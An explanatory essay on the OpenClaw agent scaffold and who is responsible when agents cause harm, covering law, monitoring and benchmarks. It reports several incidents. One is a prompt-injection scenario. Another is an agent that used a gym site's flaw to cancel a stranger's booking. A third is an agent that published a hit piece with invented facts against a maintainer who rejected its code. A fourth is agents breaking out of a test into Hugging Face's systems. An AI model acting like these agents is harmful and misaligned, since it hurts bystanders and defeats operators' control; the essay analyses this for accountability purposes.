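The features that make OpenClaw useful also make it easy to attack. The model receives the user's instructions and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to follow. If the plumber's invoice contained a hidden line telling the agent to pay a different account and forward the user's passwords, the model might request both actions. This attack is called prompt injection. Against a chatbot, it might only produce a silly answer, but an agent with a bank login could empty the account.

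Ordinary software bugs have also caused trouble. In early 2026 the project fixed a flaw that let a malicious link steal the token controlling a user's copy of OpenClaw. After one click on the link, an attacker could run commands on the user's computer. Around the same time, the company Koi Security checked 2,857 add-ons, known as skills, on OpenClaw's public marketplace and found that 341 were malicious. Many tried to trick users into installing software that steals passwords.

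Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that had found a security hole in an Australian gym's booking website. The site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this on the person at the top of the waiting list, the cancellation went through, and its user moved up from fourth place to third. A human security tester would normally have tried it on an account they owned. The agent had permission to try things, and its code had no rule about whose bookings it could change, so a stranger lost their place on the waiting list.

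Some employers and governments responded by restricting OpenClaw's use. Wired reported in February 2026 that a Meta executive had told staff to keep it off their usual work laptops, and that other technology companies had also limited its use. In March the Chinese government moved to restrict it in state agencies and state-owned companies, while local governments in several Chinese technology hubs announced support for businesses built around it. These restrictions all apply to workplaces, so they protect an employer's own data but not people outside the organization, such as a stranger on a waiting list.

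### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent, under the name MJ Rathbun, had offered a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

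The agent answered with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words. 404 Media reported that the post named Shambaugh, claimed he had decided AI agents weren't welcome and accused him of "gatekeeping". The post also contained invented facts. The agent later published an apology but left the original post up.

About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its post but not his account. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to withdraw its article because it included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

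The agent's public record shows 59 hours of continuous activity, day and night, with the attack 8 hours in. This is good evidence that the agent was running by itself, as Shambaugh says, but a person could still have sent it one short instruction at the right moment, and the record wouldn't show that.

About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The operator described the project as a social experiment in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. The operator had supervised the agent only through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". In the plumber's invoice example, this corresponds to removing the checkpoint in round 3.

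The agent's instructions were in a file known in OpenClaw as the "soul" document. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech. The operator didn't know when some of these lines had appeared, and the default version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. Shambaugh points out how tame the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's refusals, and even includes a rule against being an "asshole". That rule was only a sentence in the model's input, and no code enforced it.

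Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. These estimates depend heavily on an account that nobody can check, but the operator bears most of the responsibility in all three cases. Someone who gives a program a public blog, tells it to answer critics without asking and doesn't read what it publishes has been careless, even if the attack came as a surprise. Surprise also doesn't explain why the operator left the agent running for six days after the post.

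Nobody could hold the operator responsible, though. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's identity but decided not to publish them, and the GitHub account name didn't reveal who it was. In the United States, he could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub to hand over its records. Suing is a lot of trouble for an unpaid maintainer, and a court might treat much of the post as opinion, although the invented facts would help a defamation claim.

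The model companies weren't much better placed to notice, because the operator had switched between several providers and no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Steinberger's share of the blame is harder to judge. His default file encouraged the agent to have opinions and to change its own instructions, and OpenClaw could have required approval before an agent published anything about a named person. But that rule would be hard to code, and a user could remove it because OpenClaw is open source.

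### "The AI did it by itself"

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Its wording covers model companies, which develop AI, and operators, which use it. Scaffold developers have probably done at least one of the three things it lists.

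AB 316 changes less than it might seem to. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no defendant who had succeeded with this defence. Its best example of an attempt was by Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded a passenger about $812 because the chatbot had misinformed him about a bereavement fare.

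Business groups opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI had behaved. The final text addresses this by letting a defendant present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much other people were at fault. The person suing must still prove every part of the claim.

If Shambaugh's case had reached a Californian court, the operator couldn't have used "the agent did it" as a defense, but could have argued that nobody would expect a coding assistant to attack a reviewer. That was a reasonable argument in February 2026, since Shambaugh called the incident the first of its kind. It is much weaker for later operators, who can read about the incident. OpenClaw's developers and the model companies could have pointed to the operator's instructions, because AB 316 still lets defendants argue that someone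 else was at fault.

No court appears to have applied AB 316 to a disputed claim yet. Two California lawsuits from November 2026 may come close, but both concern agents that AI companies ran themselves. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents broke out of a test and spent roughly two and a half days inside the site's systems. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over a series of similar incidents.

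The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models. The complaint's argument therefore concerns foreseeability, which AB 316 leaves open to dispute. AB 316 may not cover a case like this, however, because it refers to harm to "the plaintiff" and here the plaintiff is the state.

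If OpenAI did remove the safeguards, the case is simpler than most involving modified products, because OpenAI is the maker, the modifier and the user. The penalties may still be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, and OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation.

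### How much a scaffold adds

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the higher score. Only the software around the model changed, so the comparison shows how much a well-fitted scaffold can add to an already excellent model, though it doesn't show that a hobbyist could achieve the same gain.

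Outsiders have managed large gains too, though not every time:

| Comparison | Simpler or earlier scaffold | Different scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with software from the start-up Poetiq (2025) | 31% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with software from the company LangChain (2026) | 52.8% | 66.5% |

Poetiq's software made the model check and revise its answers repeatedly. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle, so part of what the scaffold added was more work by the model. LangChain tuned its scaffold by studying failed runs on the same test, so the gain might be smaller on other tasks. In February 2026, the research group METR compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, with its own fairly plain scaffolds and found no statistically significant advantage for the commercial products.

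These figures compare one scaffold with another, so they understate the difference between having a scaffold and having none. A model with no tools cannot pay the plumber at all. For responsibility, adding a scaffold matters more than later improving it, because adding it lets a mistake affect someone other than the user. Improvements also matter, because users are likely to give a more reliable agent more permissions and watch it less.

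Bengio and colleagues observe that AI increasingly improves through techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, which makes the amount of computation used in training an even poorer guide to what a model can do.

### A system, in the EU's terms

The EU's one-third rule for people who modify models counts training computation, and a scaffold uses none. A scaffold may run the model thousands of times, but running a model doesn't change its parameters. Poetiq's software made each puzzle about 38 times as expensive, but none of the added expense was for training. A scaffold's author therefore can't become the model's provider under that test, however dangerous the scaffold makes the model.

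Under the AI Act, the author may instead be the provider of an AI *system*. If a company puts OpenClaw and a model into a product and sells it in the EU under its own name, the company is the provider of that system. Unless the agent has a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, the company would mainly have to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI.

OpenClaw's volunteers face less legal risk under the Act, which exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or are subject to the transparency rules. The Act also excludes people who use an AI system for a personal, non-professional purpose. An operator like MJ Rathbun's, running an agent at home as an experiment, would probably have no duties under the Act, even if the agent wrote to many strangers.

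That leaves the company that trained the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way for the developer of a model with systemic risk to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories agree to assess four dangers in particular:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
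- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The code requires a developer to test its model with the kinds of scaffold and tools that people are likely to use with it, and to try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. Just asking the model questions in a chat window isn't enough. For a model that people will run in OpenClaw, the developer must test it with a browser, a command line and a long task.

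It makes sense to give the developer this duty, because it has the money and expertise for such tests and a volunteer doesn't. However, a developer that released a model in November 2025 couldn't have tested it with the version of OpenClaw that became popular two months later. Under the code, developers should reassess a model when the way people use it changes materially, which partly addresses this problem. But a developer can act on what it finds only if it still controls access to the model.

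### Who can switch an agent off?

When an agent runs on a closed model, every round of the loop passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can watch for misuse and close accounts, as it can with fine-tuning. It can also block a particular scaffold. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools that were posing as its own coding product to run on customers' flat-rate subscriptions. In April it stopped those subscriptions from covering OpenClaw, although customers could still connect it if they paid by usage.

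Anthropic's reason in April was the strain that such tools put on a service priced for lighter use. But the episode shows that a provider can, within a day, change how a very popular scaffold operates for all its users without having to find any of them. Comma can't do that to a fork of openpilot. A provider that sells its own agent could also abuse this power by cutting off a competitor and calling it a safety measure, much as manufacturers have done with independent repair shops.

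Monitoring is also limited because the provider sees only the text that reaches its model, which may look innocent. A request to cancel a gym booking looks the same whoever the booking belongs to. An operator can also spread an agent across several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, and the companies would then have to share information about accounts to see all of the agent's activity.

Nobody has these powers over an open-weight model that runs on the operator's own machine. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models also tend to pass through many hands, often in different countries, which makes it harder to tell who is accountable for harm. An agent built this way may combine one company's model with a stranger's fine-tuning, a volunteer's scaffold and add-ons from a public marketplace.

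On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that pair automated tools with AI models. Some of the attackers used cheap open models, which no provider can withdraw. Others used illicitly resold access to commercial models, so an attacker whose account is closed may just buy another from the reseller.

The centre also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The organisation under attack may often be the party that can prevent this sort of harm most cheaply. The Australian gym could have protected its waiting list by having its website check who was cancelling a booking, which would have worked against any agent on any model. Shambaugh had no equivalent precaution to take, because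 people can't secure their reputations against a stranger's blog post.
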